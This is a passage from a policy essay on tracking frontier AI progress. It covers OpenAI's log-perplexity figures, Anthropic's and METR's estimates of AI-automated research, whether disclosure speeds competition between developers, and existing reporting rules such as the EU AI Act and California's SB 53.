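The slower rate averages over a very uneven period. It implies a total fall of less than 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If METR had started its first line at GPT-4, the line would probably have been nearly flat and the ratio much larger than seven, so the ratio means little. It is safer to say that OpenAI's pretraining scores stalled for most of three years and then improved quickly.

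OpenAI's pretraining runs stopped growing partly because the company was short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (autumn 2025) quotes an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the old trend, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI had also found ways to improve its models after pretraining that took less compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, but OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5. Researchers at Epoch AI already expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so a renewed fall in log-perplexity was foreseeable before AI was doing much of the research.

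gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, builds this into an explanation for the whole break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up with computing power it had not been using for this. gw criticises METR for not including this explanation, and calls it the hypothesis that any other has to beat.

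OpenAI's own account is close to gw's. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI had no obvious reason to play down its AI's role in a post warning about automated research, so its account is fairly good evidence that automation was not the main cause.

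If the faster progress came from a backlog of ideas and spare chips, it should slow once they run out. If AI is doing more of the research each month, progress could continue at the new rate or speed up. Less than a year of data is not enough to show which explanation is right. Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help. The most useful would probably be the amount of compute used for each model. If models trained with the same compute had been improving no faster than before, extra chips would explain the break. If they had been improving faster, the cause would be better research, though it would still be unclear how much of that research AI had done.

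The sevenfold change also looks less dramatic beside broader measures. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen only a little faster than the public one, so OpenAI's models did not start improving seven times as fast at everything. Pretraining may have replaced later training as the main source of gains.

### Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible. One possible cause is the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not adjust for the change. If a new tokeniser divides the same text into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A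 score of 0.91 would rise to 0.96 even though the model was no worse at predicting the text.

An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. OpenAI could remove the doubt by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text, which is the same for every tokeniser.

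Release dates could also distort the curve. A company may release several products based on the same pretrained model, or hold a finished model back for months. If OpenAI reused an old pretrained model throughout 2025 while training better ones, a chart by release date would show no progress for a year and then a sudden jump. Using the date each pretraining run ended would correct this.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but random error is unlikely to explain the break. Loss has fallen by about 0.15 since GPT-4. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the errors are independent, a sample of only 100,000 tokens gives a standard error of about 0.006. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but OpenAI tests every model on the same text, which makes comparisons between them more reliable.

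The choice of text is a more serious problem than the amount. A model can improve at predicting one company's code without improving equally at other things. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the common practice of reporting a single score on one mixed body of text, and introduces a test that covers 546 separate domains of English and code. Separate scores like these would show whether OpenAI's recent gains extend to law or medicine. OpenAI's programmers also use its models to write code. If the sample contains some of that code, newer models may predict it easily because they resemble the models that wrote it.

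Comparing developers is harder than comparing one developer's models. Developers use different test sets, and one that trained on text similar to the test would score higher without having a more capable model. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, replies that developers committed to transparency can find ways to make their scores comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase replies that comparability can wait, because the direction of each company's own scores is the most useful information at first. That is true for forecasters, who want to know whether progress is speeding up. But the direction of a company's own scores doesn't help with a common limit, or help a developer judge whether a rival is three weeks behind.

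The strongest objection to log-perplexity as a limit is that it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and teach it to reason in writing before it replies. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from these later stages, and the time horizon of its models grew from minutes to hours. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of this progress.

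Pachocki wants to combine log-perplexity with other measurements, though he has not specified which, because a developer that had reached a limit on pretraining could otherwise spend the saved compute on reinforcement learning. He also notes that new algorithms can make the stages of training harder to distinguish, so developers might disagree about which work the limit applied to.

The score also has a floor, because nobody can predict every token with certainty, and OpenAI does not know where that floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.3, the same step would remove only a fifth. Near the floor, a small change in the score could mean a large change in ability, so equal steps between successive limits would allow larger and larger gains in ability.

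### Which developers followed

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported OpenAI's post. Head Topics reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later training stages. At OpenAI's recent pace, 0.819 is about four and a half months behind 0.76. However, PYMNTS reports that Suleyman cautions that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

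Microsoft had disclosed details of this model in October, before OpenAI's post. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls the model MAI-Base-2, reports that Microsoft gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and said pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or up to twice as much with 8-bit numbers. Meta used nearly as much for Llama 3.1 in 2024. A competitor that combines the score with these training details can estimate roughly how little compute it now takes to match the base of a recent OpenAI model, which it could not do from either alone.

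Microsoft's response is also weak evidence of what an ordinary rival would do, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, is its main cloud partner, and has a licence to its models and products until 2032. That relationship may explain why Microsoft could use a test set made from OpenAI's private code.

Anthropic is a better test, because it competes directly with OpenAI and had guarded this kind of data. On 30 November the blog Don't Worry About the Vase called on it to publish its scores or explain why the measure was poor. Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve. He calls OpenAI's post a valuable contribution and says he is "responding in kind". Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

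Kaplan gives OpenAI's post as his reason, which is direct evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. Anthropic probably needed less persuasion than usual, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing in September, and Pachocki cited him in support of his own proposal. The figures may also have been ready. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, suspected that METR had already seen them while preparing its confidential report on Anthropic, though he had no inside information.

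Economists have a theory of why more laboratories might publish their progress. If companies can easily prove how good they are, the best one publishes first. Buyers or investors then assume that the silent companies are worse than average, so the best of those publishes too, and so on until any company that stays silent looks weak. The theory fits companies that want to look strong, but it requires proof and comparable scores, neither of which exists yet for AI capabilities. A developer might also prefer to look weak if it feared regulation or wanted its rivals to relax.

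Developers have made more progress on sharing measurements than on agreeing on limits. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he offers Anthropic's own proposal. He says Anthropic aims to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their successors) without human oversight. A limit on pretraining loss would serve that aim only indirectly, because a company could automate its research with a model well within the limit.

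These disclosures provide no evidence yet on whether they reduced racing, and a developer can publish its curve without slowing down. Measuring an effect would require comparing training schedules, testing times and safety budgets before and after November 2026, and ruling out other causes, such as the safety incidents of that summer. The announcements contain no such comparison.

### How much research AI already does

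Log-perplexity measures the models a laboratory produces. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how far AI has taken over the research used to develop their models.

Anthropic's index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for the company's research agents. In it, OpenAI also announces that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities.

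| Measure | Published change | Who produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Falling by 0.022 a year before February 2026, 0.156 since | OpenAI, by a fixed calculation |

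The two measures of research cannot be compared directly. A company whose agents fail most long tasks could still have AI lead a quarter of its work, if that quarter consisted of short tasks. OpenAI's success rate also includes tasks where people helped. In September, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, the agents completed fewer than 18 per cent of such tasks without help.

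Anthropic's share could rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the projects, but the researchers are doing the same work as before. How much this matters depends on whether the index weights work by its importance or only counts it.

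Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another uncertainty. If the rater is always a little too generous, the ratings will be too high, but their trend will still be informative. If a newer model replaces the rater halfway through and judges differently, the trend could be wrong too. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the same work, but outsiders would need access to confidential research to do so.

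METR got such access for its report on Anthropic. It attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI doing research. TheZvi notes that two of Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, had already estimated speedups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 times. METR's result therefore supports Anthropic's earlier estimates, although METR depended on Anthropic for the data.

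The doubling is hard to explain by the index alone. If Claude had finished its 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The remaining increase must come from Claude's help with work that people lead, from extra research that Claude made possible, or from causes other than AI, such as more compute. The share of work that an AI leads is therefore a poor guide for competitors who want to know how much faster a rival is moving.

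Publishing more detail also exposes a company to more criticism. Naam based his criticism of AI benchmarks on figures from OpenAI and Google, and he used OpenAI's figures to call its agents unreliable. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures of the same detail and quality, and a single percentage from the company gave him almost nothing to test.

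## How disclosure can speed up competition

Anthropic let METR publish a finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but removed most of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to go public, so it had ordinary business reasons for secrecy too.

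Publication can speed up AI development in several ways. Rivals may learn which research pays off, investors and governments may put in more money, companies may announce capacity to deter one another, developers may start competing on a public measure, and talk of a race may persuade people to join one.

### Showing rivals what works

AI developers have more ideas than they can afford to test at full scale. Suppose a company has ten equally promising methods, only one of them works, and each test costs $200 million. If it tests them one at a time, it will need 5.5 tests on average, for $1.1 billion. If a rival's results show which method works, it needs only one test, for $200 million. The company saves this money even if the rival discloses only enough to identify the method, without explaining how to implement it.

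The publication of scaling laws is the best-documented example. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that log-perplexity fell smoothly as compute grew, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Other laboratories then built very large models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

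In 2022 DeepMind published better advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which recommended increasing model size and training text equally. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text with about the same compute, and it did better on most tests. Less than a year later Meta trained the largest version of its first Llama model on as much text as Chinchilla, and said DeepMind's result had inspired its approach.

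Publication therefore had a documented effect on how competitors used their compute, though it did not always speed them up. OpenAI's paper gave rivals a reason to use more compute, but also led them to use it inefficiently for two years.

A developer can reveal a lot even when it keeps its method secret. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score in a mathematics contest rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its method. DeepSeek had already been using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics before o1, so it may have needed only encouragement to pursue that approach further.

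Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 by saying that the company would bring some releases forward. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a competitor's disclosure changed a company's schedule. He did not say whether OpenAI would shorten any testing to release sooner.

Anthropic's redactions probably kept its methods secret, but the published conclusions still showed rivals where to look. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimated very roughly that 80 per cent of it came from using AI in research. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants rather than leaving them to work alone, so a competitor that had been waiting for fully independent AI researchers could conclude that it should not wait.

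Sharing safety research can have the same effect. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them perform better. A leading country may refuse to share such work because a rival could gain more from it. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols, may be better suited to cooperation.

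### Attracting money and political support

Investors are more likely to fund AI companies if they believe a valuable capability is near. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia told company founders that the performance of AI agents on long tasks was the "one exponential curve to bet on", and cited METR. Sequoia's *2026* starts from agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes, assumes a doubling every seven months, and predicts that they will manage a full day's work by 2028 and a year's work by 2034. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at that rate but 16 months at the four-month rate that later became common. An investor using the newer figures would therefore have had even more reason to hurry.

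*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that a Google DeepMind engineer called METR's test many people's first introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. But none of this shows that anyone invested because of the chart. Sequoia had been funding AI companies for years, and an investor that already owns shares in such companies has a reason to publicise good news about them.

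*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows a clearer link between a forecast and money. It extended trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. His backers evidently found the forecast persuasive, though buying existing shares in a listed company does not directly pay for its next data centre.

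Forecasts have also reached governments. JD Vance, the US vice president, told a New York Times interviewer in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario written largely as a warning about racing. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Reading the scenario doesn't seem to have convinced him that racing was safe or that the United States should stop. He might well have given the same answer without reading it.

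These examples are plausible, but they are anecdotes, and events in late 2025 count against a large effect. Many people in Silicon Valley were then postponing their forecasts for AGI to the 2030s. Sequoia's *AI in 2026* describes this shift and warns that the largest technology companies might find their new data centres outdated before AGI arrived. Later forecasts should have slowed spending if early ones were driving it, but the four largest spenders projected at least $640 billion of capex for 2026, compared with just over $400 billion in 2025. Customers' demand for computing was also growing, and may have mattered much more to the companies than AGI forecasts did.

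More detailed disclosure can also make progress look less impressive. An investor who saw only METR's chart would expect agents to be much better at long research tasks than Naam found using OpenAI's and Google's own figures.

### The dispute about measurement groups

Some people in AI safety now doubt whether independent groups should measure general capabilities at all. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, written by someone who helped make a task for METR's suite, argues that METR's chart is more useful to AI companies and their investors than to the public, which already has some idea of what AI can do from using it. Its preferred alternative is for METR to do more work that suggests how AI development should change, such as testing whether people can monitor a model's behaviour. It also concedes that governments may use the chart well.

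METR's defenders reply that the leading companies already believe AI may soon do its own research, whereas the public and most officials do not. On this view, the chart mainly informs people who could restrain the companies. The defenders add that METR takes some steps to avoid encouraging competition. It does not publish a leaderboard or colour the models by company, and it keeps many of its tasks private.

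Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR later separated, defended sharing such information in 2023. He thought it could attract investment in AI agents but would still reduce risk overall. If developers neglect agents while the underlying models keep improving, somebody may later learn to use those models much better, causing a sudden jump in capability. Earlier investment would spread the same progress over more time. This argument is much weaker now that every leading developer is investing heavily in agents.

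The timing also makes it hard to blame METR for the trend. A commenter on the essay points out that METR first published the chart in March 2025, so it could not have influenced the models on the original curve. Progress did become faster afterwards, but METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research. (A company might have automated its research sooner because of the chart, but nobody has produced evidence of this.)

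Measurement groups can also help developers by accident. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies give it free access to their models. Neither arrangement shows that a company developed AI faster as a result, but both give critics reason to ask who benefits from the measurements.

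### Announcing capacity to deter rivals

A company may announce new data centres to convince competitors that they cannot win. Economists worked out when such a message is believable while studying established firms that want to keep new ones out. *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Michael Spence, 1977) showed how an established firm could hold spare capacity and threaten to flood the market if anyone entered. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Avinash Dixit, 1980) argued, however, that a newcomer would ignore the threat if carrying it out would cost the established firm too much.

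Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total amount sold. Capacity costs 20 per unit of output, production costs another 20 per unit, and a newcomer must also pay a fixed 200 to enter. If neither firm has built capacity, each will produce 20 units and the price will be 60. The newcomer will enter, because its profit will be 20 × 20 − 200 = 200.

Now suppose the established firm has already built capacity for 32 units. That money is already spent, so producing another unit costs it only 20, and it will use all of its capacity even if the newcomer enters. The newcomer would then do best by producing 14 units at a price of 54, but its profit would be 14 × 14 − 200 = −4, so it stays out. The established firm earns 896, slightly less than the 900 it would make with 30 units and no threat of entry. If it had only announced the 32 units, the newcomer would have entered and made its profit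 of 200.

In Dixit's model, only money that a company cannot get back deters rivals. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in four years, and Elon Musk immediately said that the companies did not have the money. A signed contract that a developer must pay for in any case is more convincing than an announcement. But computing capacity is easy to rent out, so a developer that owns too much can recover some of its money and may not have to use all of that capacity against a rival.

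Companies in other industries seem to build spare capacity as a deterrent less often than the theory might suggest. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examined 38 chemical products and found that established producers rarely built it to keep others out. They usually had spare capacity because demand varied and plants came in large sizes.

Announcing plans to expand can encourage competitors to expand too. Maura Doyle and Christopher Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, studied the production plans that American carmakers announced through the trade press. When one company announced higher production, its rivals tended to raise theirs. They found this consistent with companies learning about demand from one another, since a company that plans to build more cars probably expects to sell them. AI companies could also treat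 a competitor's capex as a sign of demand, although data centres are harder to change than production plans.

For AI, deterrence by announcement remains only a theory. According to Kantrowitz (2026), in *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has made clear that the company hopes to set itself apart partly by how much compute it accumulates. But Brockman also said that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. If he believes that, OpenAI has good reason to build even if doing so deters no competitors.

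### When investors object

Publishing spending plans can also expose a company to pressure to spend less. In October 2025 Meta said it would spend $70–72 billion that year, mostly on computing, and its shares fell 10 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that building capacity early would prepare Meta for the most optimistic cases, in which superintelligence arrives sooner. Transformer's *The markets aren’t bracing for an AI crash* attributes the fall to doubts about whether Meta could profit from AI. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Meta did not sell computing power to other companies.

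Investors did not object to high spending in itself. Amazon raised its forecast from $118 billion to $125 billion in the same week, and its shares rose by more than 10 per cent because its cloud business was doing well. Microsoft's shares fell only slightly after it raised its forecast from $88 billion to $120 billion. Google also raised its forecast, from $85 billion to $91–93 billion. The four increases that week were unlikely to be responses to one another, since the companies could hardly have rewritten their budgets within days.

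The fall in Meta's share price is well documented, but there is no sign that it restrained the company's spending. Three months later Meta forecast capex of $115–135 billion for 2026, and its shares rose because its advertising business was growing quickly. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders can sell but cannot overrule him. Investors might have more influence over a developer that needs to borrow or sell new shares to pay for its chips.

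### Turning a measure into a target

Once a measure attracts attention, developers have a reason to raise their scores on it, either by improving the ability it is meant to measure or by preparing a model for that particular test. If companies work harder on long tasks, for example, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner. Preparing only for the test does not change a model's abilities much, but rivals may still hurry because they believe the score.

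METR's chart was easy to influence in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks of that length and that their topics were public. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could train its model on similar problems, and solving one or two more tasks would raise the model's horizon. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Companies were already training their models on these subjects for commercial reasons, so they could have raised their scores without trying to.

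A small gain on METR's tasks translates into a large gain on its time-horizon chart. A commenter on the post calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 per cent on the tasks overall and GPT-5 scored 70 per cent, yet Opus's time horizon was about twice as long. Researchers at METR defend the conversion because people's times on the tasks are spread over a wide range. METR also publishes the uncertainty in its estimates, but not every reader takes it into account. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours but still helped create an impression of accelerating progress.

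Companies have prepared models for other public rankings. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation to a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released ranked far lower. This shows that Meta gamed a public ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking led anyone to develop AI faster.

The argument that a public trend can speed up progress relies mostly on the example of computer chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, a trend now known as Moore's law. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes him as saying in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies recognised that they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Chip companies and their suppliers also used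 the trend to plan the next generation of equipment together.

AI developers would find METR's trend harder to use as a plan. A chip maker can calculate how small the next generation of components has to be and order machines to make them, but no laboratory knows which changes will double a time horizon. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to beat each other's time-horizon scores, but it gives no example of a decision that either company made for that reason. An employee of one laboratory has said that the laboratory cares about long tasks and AI research for reasons unrelated to METR's chart. The claim that the chart accelerates development is therefore plausible at best, and the evidence for it is anecdotal.

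### Talking about a race

Developers may join a race simply because they hear that others are racing. Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both pace themselves. A developer that races gains 6 whatever the other does, and one that paces itself while its rival races gains nothing. If *q* is the chance that the rival will race, pacing is better only when 10 × (1 − *q*) > 6, which means *q* must be below 0.4. If news stories about a race raised both developers' estimates of *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, both would race. Each would then see the other racing and conclude that the stories had been right.

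In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing yet. It could encourage companies and governments to neglect safety, and make it harder for them to discuss the risks openly or cooperate. They suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead. By the time Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), American politicians and AI companies had begun to speak of a race with China for superintelligence. He found little evidence that China was pursuing superintelligence, and worried that the United States might create a race by acting as if it already existed.

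It is hard to tell how much harm race rhetoric does, because people also talk about races when they are already competing. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* describes a personal feud between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic and a contest for staff and customers. When the US government broke with Anthropic over military uses of AI in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The two companies would probably have competed fiercely even if journalists had never called it a race.

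The idea that race talk causes racing is therefore still only a theory, but it is plausible, and the missile gap shows how a false belief about a rival can influence spending. Monitoring could also do some good here. If China's largest known data centres are small and China is not building bigger ones, publishing that fact should lower *q*. A report that the two countries are nearly level would raise *q*, even if neither had meant to race.

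### What rivals already know

Leading developers learn a lot about one another without public monitoring. Researchers change employers, and California law generally does not let a company stop them from joining a competitor. The same few suppliers sell chips and cloud computing to several developers, and anyone can pay to test a rival's released model. If competitors already know most of what monitors publish, publication mainly informs governments and the public and should do little to speed up competition.

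Microsoft's response to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures supports this. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) dates both OpenAI's post and Microsoft's score on the same private test to Sunday 22 November. Microsoft had probably run the test before OpenAI published anything. As OpenAI's partner, though, Microsoft knows much more about the company than Google or Anthropic does.

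But some disclosures do seem to have surprised competitors. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reports. He delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, OpenAI told some staff about a promising new model, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains*. If OpenAI had known how strong Gemini 3 would be, it could have moved people to ChatGPT earlier. But it may have foreseen the model's abilities and been surprised only by how much customers liked it.

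Observers can easily exaggerate such a response, as the code red also shows. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks, but Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said that the company had been working on the model for many months and that it was not a direct answer to Google. She acknowledged that the extra resources had helped. The delayed projects reportedly included advertising and shopping features, so OpenAI was moving resources from side projects to its main product, and there is no evidence that it cut safety testing.

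People who work closely with developers can also misjudge what is happening inside them. METR had tested companies' models for years, yet its team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to TheZvi. KSL reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. A rival that relied on that report would have underestimated Anthropic. TheZvi argues that outsiders should have believed people inside the laboratories, who had been saying for some time that progress was very fast. But companies often claim to be making fast progress, so a competitor may give more weight to an independent report.

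Developers therefore probably know a good deal about one another's chips and released products, but much less about unreleased models and the pace of internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both treated this second kind of information as valuable to competitors. Pachocki published some of it despite the downside, which METR has confirmed was real, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Anthropic removed much of it from METR's report. The argument that rivals already know everything is weak for this kind of information.

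### How to test for an effect

AI spending has been rising almost continuously, so an increase after a disclosure is not enough to show that the disclosure caused it. For example, on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors worried that DeepSeek's R1 meant developers would need fewer chips. Within two weeks, Google and Amazon had announced much larger capital spending for the year. DeepSeek might have made them hurry, but they had almost certainly prepared those budgets before most people had heard of R1.

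A better test would compare developers for whom the news was useful with similar companies for whom it was not. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures showed that pretraining was producing gains again, so rivals that responded should have moved compute into pretraining. Suppose that developers of language models increased their planned pretraining compute by 30 per cent over the next six months, while companies that train other kinds of AI model increased theirs by 20 per cent. The disclosure might then account for the extra 10 percentage points, provided that both groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. The same comparison for days of safety testing would show whether the extra speed came with less testing.

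Researchers would need confidential records to study this, because developers do not publish the share of compute they spend on pretraining or how long they test their models. The effects of individual disclosures would also be hard to separate, because Anthropic's prospectus, OpenAI's figures and METR's report on Anthropic all came out within a month in autumn 2026.

Researchers can test more cleanly whether METR's chart attracts investment by studying the chart's errors. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that shortened recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed. If investors rely on the chart, funding for companies that build AI agents should have weakened after the correction. When time horizons double every four months, even a 20 per cent cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks, so the effect would be small and easy to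 miss. A researcher could get more data by checking whether investment tracked the chart's random errors over several years, once later tests have shown which models METR had overestimated.

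## Reporting rules and proposals: who sees which figures, when, and how they are checked

A reporting rule can give officials the confidential records that outside researchers lack, without necessarily revealing them to competitors. Its designers must decide what developers report, in how much detail, how soon and to whom, and who checks the reports.

### What each choice gains and loses

Publishing a figure makes it available to everyone who could use it, including rivals, and can't be undone. If a regulator keeps the figure confidential, a developer deciding whether to spend three months on testing learns nothing new about its rivals. The regulator could tell the developer, without showing any data, that no competitor is within six months of catching up. But if the regulator gives this reassurance whenever it is true, a developer that doesn't receive it will conclude that a competitor is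 close.

An independent body can publish its conclusions and withhold the evidence, as METR did in its report on Anthropic. This protects trade secrets but persuades only readers who already trust the body.

Delay makes a figure less useful to rivals, but also to anyone watching for danger. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.5, and a six-month-old figure by a factor of 2.1. Researchers studying trends can still use old figures because they know which date each one describes, but an official who wants early warning that a company is automating its research needs current ones.

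If five developers report their compute and the regulator publishes only the total, each can subtract its own figure and learn what the other four have together. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. Totals are good enough for forecasting when a capability will arrive, but readers can learn little from them about who is ahead. They would learn more from a breakdown of each company's compute by use, but so would rivals, who could see the company's strategy, and the figures would depend on how the company sorts its own work.

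Checking takes time, so figures published quickly tend to be less reliable. Listed companies in the United States deal with this by publishing unaudited accounts every quarter and audited ones every year, and AI developers could report their compute the same way.

### What the law already requires

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models. Developers must provide the technical documentation, which covers training compute, training time and energy use, only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request.

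California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a short report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

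New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

The US government briefly collected much more about compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the finished models. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

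| Rule | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | List of models with systemic risk; summary of training data | Notifications; training compute, training time and energy use on request |
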